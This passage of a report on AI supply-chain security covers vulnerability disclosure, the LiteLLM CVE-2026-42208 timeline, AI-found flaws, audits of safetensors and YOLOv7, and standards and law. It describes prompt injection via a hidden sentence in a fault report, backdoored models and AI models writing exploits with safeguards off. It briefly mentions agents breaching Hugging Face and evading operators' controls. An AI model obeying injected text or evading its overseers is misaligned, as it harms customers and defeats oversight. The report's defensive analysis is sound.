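The phishing case is limited because its 9,000 pages were ones the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had used gradients well enough to make the detector confidently call a fake page harmless, the sample would probably have missed that page. Apruzzese and colleagues admit in their presentation that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

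Some successful attacks are discovered only because a victim reports them. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that employees at five companies had reported over ten months, all of which had got past every security layer the companies used. The collection would not include messages that also fooled their recipients. The study is good evidence that detectors miss attacks, but it doesn't show that the senders used any academic method.

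Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right that simple attacks were far more common than sophisticated ones when they wrote, because simple attacks still worked and criminals had little reason to try anything harder. But the absence of sophisticated attacks from the records is only weak evidence that nobody had tried one.

Another reply is that research on uncommon attacks gives defenders time to prepare. If firms block the easiest attacks, attackers will move to the next easiest, and once someone has written a program to do a difficult calculation, others can run it without understanding the calculation. Defences can also take a long time to develop, as the work on altered images shows, so waiting until such attacks are common would leave firms unprotected for years.

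Research on gradient-based attacks may help even against attackers who only guess. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a working malware detector with an attack called GCG, which uses the gradient to pick promising changes to a file, then tries many of them and keeps the best. The paper addresses the objection that real attackers don't use gradients. It assumes that such an attacker would follow much the same procedure but choose the changes at random. The gradient mainly makes the search more efficient, so a test that uses it may find weaknesses that a patient guesser would eventually find too.

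An engineer at a firm of fifteen people doesn't need to defend against every published attack. She would do better to pin her dependencies and check the gateway's password first. The case for preparing early applies mostly to researchers and large suppliers, whose work she will eventually install.

### Attack methods that became tools

Some academic work did reach engineers as software for testing models. CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox are libraries of published attacks that developers can run without working out the mathematics. According to Kumar and colleagues, TensorFlow's security guidance linked to such tools by 2020. Two years later, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had an online community where Grosse and colleagues could look for practitioners to answer their questionnaire.

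This was probably possible because the libraries work with models that developers already have, don't require giving outsiders access to the company's data, and can test a model without changing the product or lowering its accuracy. Adopting a new defence usually requires much more.

Adoption of the libraries was still limited, given that 22 of the 25 organisations that answered Kumar and colleagues in 2020 said they lacked the right tools. The libraries also covered adversarial examples better than model stealing or attacks that recover training data, although the organisations were more worried about the latter two.

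## How quickly can a flaw be reported, fixed and rolled out?

When somebody outside a project finds a security flaw in it, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them a fixed period to release a fix before the details become public. That period is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK*, a preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) that reviews what AI systems can do in vulnerability research. The maintainers check that the flaw is real, write and test a fix, release it, and publish an advisory listing the affected and fixed versions. Users then have to hear about the new version and install it.

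The private period protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that others rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, someone else would find about 1.4 percent of them within 90 days, so keeping a flaw private for that long was usually safe.

A flaw may need more than one fix. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in its management pages in version 1.84.0, then strengthened the fix in later patches to four release lines.

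### One flaw from repair to attack

The SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's key check, CVE-2026-42208, went through this process in April 2026. An attacker needed no key, because the faulty query ran before the gateway accepted or rejected the caller. The date of the fixed version comes from The Hacker News (2026), and the times of the advisories and the first attack come from Clark's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), written for the security company Sysdig. The last two dates come from the security company SOCRadar.

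| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | LiteLLM releases the fixed version, 1.83.7 |
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory on its own repository page |
| 24 April, 16:17 | The advisory enters GitHub's global database, which Dependabot and similar tools use |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attempt to exploit the flaw |
| 29 April | LiteLLM describes the flaw on its blog |
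| 8 May | CISA adds it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 11 May | Deadline for US federal agencies to deal with it |

LiteLLM doesn't say when it received the private report, so the time it took to write the repair is unknown.

Sysdig's headline figure of 36 hours from disclosure to attack counts from the flaw's entry in the global database. The attack came more than five days after LiteLLM's own advisory and about a week after the fixed version was released. An engineer who followed LiteLLM's releases could have upgraded well before the attack, even with a three-day installation delay. One who relied on Dependabot would have had a day and a half, from Friday afternoon to early Sunday morning. The database entry appeared nearly four days after LiteLLM's advisory, and during that time attackers could read the advisory while many automatic alerts had not yet been triggered.

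Clark attributes the attempts to one operator using two internet addresses. The operator went straight for the database tables that hold callers' keys, the passwords for model providers and the gateway's settings, which suggests some knowledge of how LiteLLM names its tables. Those names are in LiteLLM's public code. Clark thinks an attacker needed only the advisory and the code, not a published exploit.

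Sysdig did not see anyone use stolen passwords afterwards, and Clark doesn't call the incident a confirmed compromise. CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, so its entry is evidence that attackers were using this one by early May, though it's unclear whether they got anything. By early October, SOCRadar had counted 33 public code repositories for exploiting the flaw, but it notes that this measures attackers' capability rather than actual attacks.

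Upgrading also does not cancel a password that an attacker has already copied. Clark advises anyone whose vulnerable gateway was reachable from the internet to replace every password stored in it, even without evidence of theft. LiteLLM gave users a way to search their database's history for signs of an attack. Users can easily forget both tasks after upgrading.

### Reporting a learned weakness

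Suppose a researcher finds that one sentence, hidden in a fault report, makes the heat pump firm's model request other customers' addresses. LiteLLM's maintainers could identify a faulty query, replace it and list the affected versions, but here it is hard to say what the flaw is. A reworded sentence may work just as well, so the flaw could be that sentence, a family of similar sentences, or the model's general inability to separate instructions from data. If the developer trains the model to refuse the original sentence, the researcher may reasonably say that the flaw is still there, and a 90-day deadline is not much use when they disagree about what counts as a repair.

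It is also unclear who should get the report. The developer trained the model, another company may have compressed it, and the firm fine-tuned it. Competing models may respond to the same sentence. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, note that jailbreaks and other flaws can carry over between companies' models. They propose that AI flaws be reported on a standard form, and that model developers run disclosure programmes and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. They also want a shared system for passing each report to everyone the flaw may affect, since telling one developer does little for the users of another's model.

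It is unclear how far developers have adopted these proposals. Bug bounties written for ordinary software can exclude such flaws. For example, the researcher with the hidden sentence would probably get nothing under LiteLLM's program.

A developer who accepts the report may still decide not to fix the flaw. Lohn and Hoffman describe a bug that OpenAI noticed in GPT-3, an early large language model. Correcting the data and retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million, and OpenAI decided the bug wasn't serious enough to justify that. Fine-tuning a finished model is much cheaper, but it changes weights that also affect unrelated answers. Lohn and Hoffman cite early indications that defending against one attack can make another easier. For example, a defence against pictures altered to hide a tank might make it easier to create pictures in which the model detects a tank that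 isn't there. The developer would therefore have to retest the whole model, and the firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version.

Because the developer can do so little, Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to inform users and focus on ways to reduce the harm. Currently, people sometimes keep a flaw secret because it can't be patched. The UK government, for instance, does not disclose flaws in software it considers vulnerable by design, because it sees no benefit in fixing one flaw among many. If governments and developers treated language models the same way, the engineer might never hear about the sentence, even though she could limit the email tool that makes it dangerous.

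They also want disclosures to include working exploits, so that users can test their own fine-tuned copies. But if the exploit is a prompt injection, a fraudster may be able to attack the engineer's service with the same sentence she uses to test it.

### Finding flaws with AI

Ordinary software flaws are now much easier to find. Lbath and colleagues collected more than 50,000 sources on AI systems that find, prove and repair flaws. AI agents did most of the reading and scoring, and two of the researchers checked every dated result they kept. The team concludes that by October 2025, agents could do all three jobs on real software without human help.

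The quality of the findings varies widely. Independent firms assessed 1,752 findings from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected partners, and confirmed 90.6 percent of them. In 2025, only about 5 percent of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, proved valid. The maintainer who complained about those reports described a high volume of good ones in 2026.

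The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the 39,638 it had gained in the same months a year earlier. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but the real number is probably higher because most records don't list any tool. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for those from outside issuers such as bug bounty programmes. This suggests that the owners of code have so far gained the most from the new tools. AI may not have caused the whole increase, though, and CVE counts also depend on how many flaws people register.

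Restricting the best models delays the spread of these abilities by months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Users can also easily remove an open model's safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare. AISI ran controlled tests on cyber tasks and simulated networks, so the results don't show how many attackers use such models.

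If many people run similar tools on the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate of 5.7 percent a year doubtful. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used on many websites, within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. One case isn't enough to establish a new rate, but the Linux rule seems sensible, since keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users once attackers know about it.

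### Writing exploits from published repairs

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed. This often used to take a specialist weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do it.

In one test, researchers gave AI models the code changes for 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with copies of the program from before and after each fix. The models had no internet access and did not get the security advisories. An exploit counted only if it could read a secret file through the old version and failed on the new one. Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two.

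A second test used 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. None of the other models produced one.

Firefox's fixes appear in its public source code before users can install them, with a median gap of 19 days in this sample. The first exploit could therefore have existed more than two weeks before the fixed browser was released. The same risk applies to any open-source project that develops fixes in public and releases them later.

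The tests covered only part of a real attack. Xiao and colleagues ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits required an account on the machine. A criminal would still have to choose victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The researchers also switched off the public models' safeguards. They reported the time for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so a single attempt would often take longer or fail. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the models it tested, but Lbath and colleagues cite a separate test by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only public information.

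Records of real attacks show much less change. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that entered CISA's catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record. The median gap was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and 24 to 30 percent of each year's entries were added on or before the date of their CVE record. In 2026, the median time from CVE record to public exploit code was five days, slightly longer than in earlier years.

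These records could miss some acceleration in attacks. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw 12 days after Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it, so a listing can come well after attacks begin. A median of a few days also has little room to fall. But the share of very early listings hasn't risen, as it probably would have if attackers were now routinely turning published patches into attacks within hours.

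Security companies give more dramatic figures. Clark told SC Media that attackers took 23 days on average to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 and now take hours. Lbath and colleagues report that the security company Mandiant estimated the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning attacks began a week before the patch. These averages can't describe the same set of flaws, and both companies sell protection against such attacks. Mandiant's average had already fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

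Attackers use AI agents, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents. An AI system can also do damage when nobody intended an attack. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face.

### More reports than repairs

AI agents can also write repairs. According to Lbath and colleagues, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Defense Factory, a system for selected partners, had a rollback rate of 0.53 percent. This is good evidence that its repairs seldom broke anything, but weaker evidence that they removed the flaws, because a repair that leaves the flaw in place may cause no noticeable trouble. Maintainers accepted 69 percent of the patches from another programme. Lbath and colleagues consider repair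 the least measured part of the field.

Repairs have not become noticeably faster overall. The Zero Day Initiative gives software companies 120 days to fix the flaws it reports to them. In a sample of 1,417 of its published advisories, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 repaired flaws. Google fixed flaws in its Chrome browser faster, with a median of 16 to 26 days for outside reports that named an AI system as the finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026.

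A median repair time includes only flaws that somebody has repaired. It can stay the same while thousands of reports wait, so Lbath and colleagues also counted how many reports led to a repair:

| Programme | How the reports arrived | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Automated tests built into the project's work | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports from Google's researchers | 376 | 93% |
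| Big Sleep | Selected reports from Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Automated reports on Linux, in bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm | AI findings, in bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | AI findings, in bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Together, the two Anthropic rows contain nearly 4,500 reports that had not led to a repair by early November 2026. Some were probably too recent to have been fixed, and the programmes cover different software and flaws of differing severity, so the way a report arrived can't explain all of the difference between them. The low share for syzbot dates from before language models were finding flaws. Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and AI has since added more.

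Lbath and colleagues suggest that people who find flaws report only those they have confirmed, with a proposed repair for each. They see more promise in maintainers scanning their own code, and three software companies that did so reported many times more fixes than before. A small project may still struggle, since someone has to check that each proposed repair works and doesn't break anything else.

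### Repairs that nobody installs

LiteLLM announced 38 security fixes in its July update, according to the titles on its blog. A fix protects users only after they install it. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that a patch for programs on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90 percent of a company's machines. Automatic updating is quicker. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch typically offers a patch to 90 percent of enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. In their test, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update.

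Verizon reported that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Verizon sells security services to businesses, so it benefits from alarming figures. But even a much higher percentage would leave attackers many old flaws to use.

More recently, Black Kite found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2 percent of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). Black Kite sells assessments of suppliers' security, so it has an interest in showing that suppliers are risky. The percentage counts a company with one forgotten test server the same as one whose main product is open to attack, and it doesn't show how long the flaws had been there. It gives the heat pump firm a reason to ask its suppliers about patching, but it doesn't mean that a given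 supplier has a one-in-three chance of being hacked.

### Private repairs for some users

LiteLLM plans to give organisations the most serious fixes before the public gets them, through what it now calls the Private Registry. The company announced it on 27 October 2026, declared it available on 12 November, and promises that every security fix will still become public.

In April, this would have let the organisations in the scheme upgrade before the advisory appeared. Their gateways may well include those with the most valuable passwords. The attacker who studied the advisory would then have found fewer open gateways, all belonging to users of the public package.

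If the private period lasts two weeks, the heat pump firm would run the flawed version for two weeks longer than it does now. The delay does little harm unless somebody outside the scheme learns of the flaw. In that case the firm would be worse off than it is now, because an attacker would have the details before the firm had a repair to install.

At the old rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within two weeks is about 0.2 percent. If AI has raised the yearly rate to 50 percent, the chance is about 2.6 percent. Leaks could matter more, because if 200 organisations receive the repair and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it to an attacker, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent. Apart from the 5.7 percent, these numbers are invented, but LiteLLM should probably worry at least as much about how many organisations get the repair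 as about how long they have it to themselves. An attacker might also get the repair by signing up as a customer or stealing it from one.

The company could instead release a fix to everybody and describe the flaw later, as it did with the flaw in its management pages. Every user had the same chance to upgrade, and the many other changes in the release made the fix harder to notice. Those changes hide a fix less well now that an AI model can read them all and pick out the ones that affect security. Users also had no particular reason to hurry, since nobody had told them that the release contained an urgent fix.

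For a flaw like CVE-2026-42208, which attackers can exploit without a password and which exposes many passwords, keeping the details private for a few days seems defensible. LiteLLM would have to publish immediately if there were any sign that outsiders knew about the flaw. Several weeks would be much harder to justify to users of the free package, because they would carry most of the added risk and get very little in return.

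## What can audits and standards assure about a system that keeps changing?

The heat pump firm's engineer can't read the code of every library she installs, so she relies on other people to check it. The most thorough check she is likely to find for a public library is a security audit, in which outside specialists spend a fixed period looking for flaws and then write a report. By the time she reads the report, she will usually be running a later version of the library than the one they examined.

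### What auditors examine

An audit report should state which version and parts of a system the auditors examined, what methods they used and how long they spent. In 2023 the US security company Trail of Bits published such reports on safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without executable code, and on YOLOv7, an academic image-recognition program.

In *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) examined one commit (a saved state of the code) of the safetensors library. Two consultants worked on it from 20 to 24 March. They ran programs that search code for common mistakes, read the library and its Python interface by hand, and wrote tests that feed it random data. They wanted to know, among other things, whether an attacker could run code through the library and whether it checked files properly before loading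 them.

*YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes work by two pairs of consultants. The first pair wrote a threat model with twelve scenarios, such as an attacker taking over a server that hosts training images. The second pair then reviewed the code from 7 to 16 June, concentrating on the parts those scenarios involved. They did not have time to compare each component of the model with the academic paper that describes it, and they looked closely at only the most critical helper functions.

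Both teams warn that a time-limited review can't find every flaw. The audits also leave out much that the engineer relies on. For example, the safetensors audit doesn't show whether a model's weights contain a backdoor or whether the configuration file beside them can run code. An audit of a program's code also may not cover how its maintainers release it. Outside auditors had reviewed LiteLLM's gateway before October, but the attackers got in with a leaked key.

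Even the audited version can be unclear. Crighton and colleagues identify it as commit 3b41c2c, but many of their links to specific lines lead to another commit, and some lead to the current version of the project's main branch. Someone following those links years later may see code the auditors never examined.

### Two sets of findings

| | Safetensors | YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 person-weeks | 4 person-weeks |
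| Findings | 10 | 12 |
| High severity | 0 | 5 |
| Medium severity | 3 | 2 |
| Low severity | 3 | 4 |
| Informational or undetermined | 4 | 1 |
| Repairs | 9 resolved by 26 April 2023 | none by 15 November 2023 |

The main flaw in safetensors was that the library checked for gaps between the tables of weights but not for extra data after the last one. An attacker could append a second file to create a polyglot, a file valid in two formats at once. One program might load a harmless safetensors model from it while another loaded a backdoored model in a different format. Hugging Face changed the library to reject files with extra data at the end.

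"Resolved" covers several kinds of repair. Hugging Face resolved two of the nine findings by improving the documentation. Another finding was that a tool for converting PyTorch models could run an attacker's code, because it had to open the old pickle file first. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation, but the tool can still run that code if the user confirms. The developers fixed the tenth finding, about empty tables, but then reversed the fix because PyTorch produces models that contain such tables.

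The organisations behind the audit announced the result in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The post reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. This is a weaker claim than the title's, and the post also states that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

All five serious findings in YOLOv7 could let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. In one, the program passed text from a configuration file to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. An attacker could replace a list of numbers in the file with a command and leave the rest unchanged. The auditors rated these flaws difficult to exploit because the attacker would have to get the victim to use a hostile file or folder name, but engineers often download such files from strangers.

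Crighton and colleagues also found a problem with tracing, which prepares a PyTorch model for use by recording the calculations it performs on a sample input. If the model's code takes different paths for different inputs, the recording contains only the path the sample took. They found an input for which the original and traced models gave different answers. An attacker could publish a model that misbehaves only after tracing, and a firm that tested only the original would miss it.

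Trail of Bits wrote to YOLOv7's maintainers about security flaws four times between May and July 2023 and got no answer. According to its *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), the flaws were still open when the company published them, although it had proposed a fix for one. The company stressed that YOLOv7 was an academic prototype not designed for production. But businesses were using it, and more than 3,000 people had made their own copies of the repository. A fix to the original would not have reached those copies automatically.

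### Why the file format was easier to check

Safetensors has a simple job. If a program saves tables of numbers and loads them again, it should get the same numbers back. Dahlgren and colleagues turned this into a test that generates random tables, saves and loads them, and compares the results. Anyone can run the same test on later versions. YOLOv7's maintainers, by contrast, had written no automated tests for the code's individual parts, so Crighton and colleagues expected later changes to break things that already worked.

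The safetensors library also changes slowly. According to the release list on the package page by Patry, Georges and De Kok, version 0.3.0 came out on 3 March 2023, shortly before the audit, and version 0.8.0 on 9 June 2026. The maintainers released five new minor versions in that time, or about one every eight months. The file format changes even less, and files from 2023 still load. The engineer can reasonably give some weight to an audit that is more than three years old, even though 18 releases have followed it, not counting test builds.

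However, a stable format keeps its early weaknesses. Dahlgren and colleagues wanted Hugging Face to eventually stop using JSON in the header, because different programs can interpret ambiguous JSON differently. Three years later, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) still describes a JSON header. Tens of thousands of models now use the format, so replacing it would take a huge amount of work for a fairly small gain.

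Comparing the two audits does not isolate the effects of size and stability, because the maintainers' involvement also differed. Hugging Face had helped commission the safetensors audit and had staff to act on it, while YOLOv7's maintainers never asked for one. Even a tiny format would have ended up with open findings if its maintainers were absent. Size and stability better explain why safetensors was easy to check than why its flaws were fixed.

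### How long a result lasts

LiteLLM had a new minor version every 8.4 days, or about 43 a year. A yearly audit would examine one of them, and a user who always installed the newest version would, on average, be about 21 versions past the audited one. Safetensors had a new minor version every 239 days, so a yearly audit would examine roughly two versions in three.

Dahlgren and colleagues delivered their final report, including the check on repairs, 44 days after they started the audit. LiteLLM would have had about five new minor versions in that time, and under its four-line support policy, the audited line would have lost support before the final report arrived. Auditing all 43 versions at two person-weeks each would take 86 person-weeks a year, and two person-weeks would cover only a small part of a program as large as LiteLLM.

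The figure of one in 43 overstates the problem, because most of the code stays the same from one version to the next. Suppose each release rewrites a random 1 percent of the security-relevant code. After 43 releases, about 65 percent of the audited code would be unchanged (0.99⁴³ ≈ 0.65), and much of what the auditors learned about it would still be useful.

Unchanged code can become unsafe when its environment changes. Starting MCP servers by command is safe enough on a laptop but was dangerous on LiteLLM's shared gateway, and comparing old and new code can't reveal that difference.

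When an audit finds a flaw, that result stays reliable longer than a result that nothing is wrong. Anybody can look for the line with `eval` in the current YOLOv7 code, and the finding holds until somebody removes that line. If the auditors found nothing wrong with a part of the program, there is no line to look for, and each later change makes their result a little less reliable.

### Changes that call for a new review

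A firm can require reviews when particular changes occur, as well as on scheduled dates. The table lists some reasonable triggers, along with the older evidence the firm could still use.

| Change | What to review again | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A library accepts a new kind of file or number | How it reads and measures files | Tests of other inputs, if they still pass |
| More people can reach a service | The threat model and access checks | Results for parts they can't reach |
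| An agent gets a new tool | What a misled model could do with it | Reviews of the other tools' code |
| A supplier replaces, fine-tunes or compresses a model | Attacks on the new file | The audit of the code that loads it |
| Different people can approve a release | The release pipeline | Audits of earlier releases |
| Somebody publishes a new type of attack | The parts it could affect | Results for unrelated attacks |

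Hugging Face plans to make a change of the first kind to safetensors by formalising support for numbers that take up less than one byte. Two of the three medium-severity findings in 2023 concerned the size and position of tables within a file, which are harder to calculate when two numbers share a byte. This would justify a short review of the code that calculates them, even if the maintainers consider the release minor.

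Similar mistakes still turn up in newer software. In *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) examined ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Their findings included an integer overflow in the calculation of a table's size. An integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the space set aside for it, and the program continues with a wrong and often much smaller number. Dahlgren had reported an overflow in the equivalent calculation in an audit of safetensors three years earlier.

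The ExecuTorch maintainers worked with the auditors to resolve the findings. But OSTIF, the open-source fund that commissioned the audit, reports that the audit's scope was limited and that the auditors still want a complete review of the program's components. A buyer who hears only that ExecuTorch was audited and repaired could easily miss this.

Version numbers are a poor guide to when a review is due. In the same month as the October attack, LiteLLM relaxed its rule on who could approve releases, and this required no change to the product's code.

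Reusing evidence from an earlier audit also requires proof that the parts it covers have not changed. For a model file, a matching hash is enough. For a service, the settings and the people who have access have to match too. An auditor can't get that proof for a rented model that its supplier can change without notice.

### Voluntary guidance and its revisions

Standards bodies face the same delay, because attacks change while committees write. NIST published the first edition of its taxonomy of attacks in January 2024 and a second in March 2025. The second added a section on agents and more on supply chains, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the third on 9 November 2026, two years after Anthropic published MCP, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents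 and has a separate index for them.

The taxonomy defines terms and describes attacks and remedies, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything. NIST (2026) hopes that this common language will help people write other standards. NIST's own vocabulary has since changed. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new draft therefore uses the term "SI systems", and a search for the usual term may miss it.

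NIST's Cyber AI Profile is less finished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, and NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May and is still reviewing the comments, according to its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. The next step is an initial public draft.

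The profile builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes for an organisation to achieve. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 for securing AI systems, for using AI in defence, and for resisting attacks that use AI. One recommendation is that staff should know which business results depend on AI and be able to respond when it makes a mistake. This advice could stay useful through many changes of model, but it doesn't specify which settings an engineer should change.

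The profile will be voluntary for most organisations. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that customers and regulators tend to see firms that follow such guidance as more secure, so a supplier may feel some pressure to adopt it anyway.

The European standards organisation ETSI has gone further with EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. Version 2.1.1 dates from December 2025. It is also voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding, and it mostly prescribes processes, such as threat modelling, keeping records of models and data, and testing before release. Under the standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but they could still argue about what counts as major. The standard excludes systems used only for academic research, which would exempt YOLOv7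 in its authors' laboratory but not in a company's product.

### Duties in law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It names some attacks to guard against where appropriate, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, but doesn't specify a defence. The duty falls on the system's provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The heat pump firm's chat service would probably not count as high-risk.

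These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The act also requires a provider to assess a high-risk system again after a substantial modification, which roughly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change in the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and those don't count as substantial. This avoids a new assessment after every small adjustment, but it also gives providers a reason to describe the expected changes broadly.

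Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, followed by a final report within a month. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

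LiteLLM's October release was the kind of event the incident rule describes, because it put malicious code on users' machines. Whether the rule bound BerriAI depends on how the company supplies its software in the EU, since open-source software outside commercial activity is largely exempt. The deadlines work equally well however often a product changes. But they start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, so a company that doesn't look for attacks may report one long after it happens without breaking the rule.

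In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary recommendations for AI developers whose agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The recommendations include confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notifying the government.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a yearly audit of one model would leave out the other five. Auditors could check the developer's procedures instead, since these tend to change more slowly than models. But a company can drop a procedure within days of somebody checking it, as LiteLLM's approval rule shows.

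| Text | Status in November 2026 | What it sets | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy | 2025 edition current, new draft open for comment | Terms | New editions after public comment |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, comments under review | Outcomes | Further drafts after public comment |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Mostly processes | New versions approved by standards bodies |
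| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Duties start in 2027 and 2028 | An outcome | EU legislators amend it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Applies since September 2026 | A process with deadlines | EU legislators amend it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | A process | State legislators amend it |

### Should a law name a technique?

None of these texts requires a particular defence, and recent history supports that choice. If a 2023 law had required everybody to open PyTorch files with the restricted loader, firms would have had to keep using it after its own flaw became public in 2025, while legislators debated a replacement. The malicious version of LiteLLM had a valid signature, so it would have met a legal requirement for signed releases. Legislators choosing a mandatory prompt injection filter by its published scores might well have picked one that adaptive attacks later defeated.

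A duty to achieve an outcome lets the provider change its methods without waiting for a new law. Article 15's general duty to resist outsiders who try to change a system's output seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, even though the article doesn't mention it.

One objection to requiring "appropriate" security is that nobody can test for it. A provider might stop 98 percent of a standard set of attacks and declare its model compliant, while a regulator's adaptive attacks get through nearly every time. Both could claim to have tested the same duty honestly. SC Media reports that NIST's 2025 taxonomy noted a lack of reliable benchmarks for judging defences, and that a good defence should also resist unforeseen attacks. No test can directly measure how well a defence would resist such attacks.

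This objection is strong for learned weaknesses but much weaker for ordinary software. A rule could bar anyone without valid credentials from starting a job on a computing cluster. It would have applied to Ray in 2023, an inspector could check it in a few minutes, and Anyscale could have chosen any form of login. For an agent, a rule could forbid sending customer data to an address the customer hasn't confirmed. An inspector can test the permissions on the agent's tools even if nobody can prove that the model will resist every hidden instruction. Required outcomes like these seem a better basis for law than a named product or a general demand for security.

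Someone still has to specify such outcomes for each type of system. The EU leaves much of that detail to technical standards, which committees can revise without amending the law. But standards are also slow to write, and the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems partly because the supporting standards weren't ready.

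## Which working practices keep security up with change?

Suppose the heat pump firm has to replace three parts of its chat service in one week. Version 1.1 of its language model diagnoses faults better than 1.0 but runs only on the newest inference server, which also fixes a security flaw. The supplier of the order-lookup tool is shutting down the old version at the end of the month, and the replacement can also reschedule repair visits.

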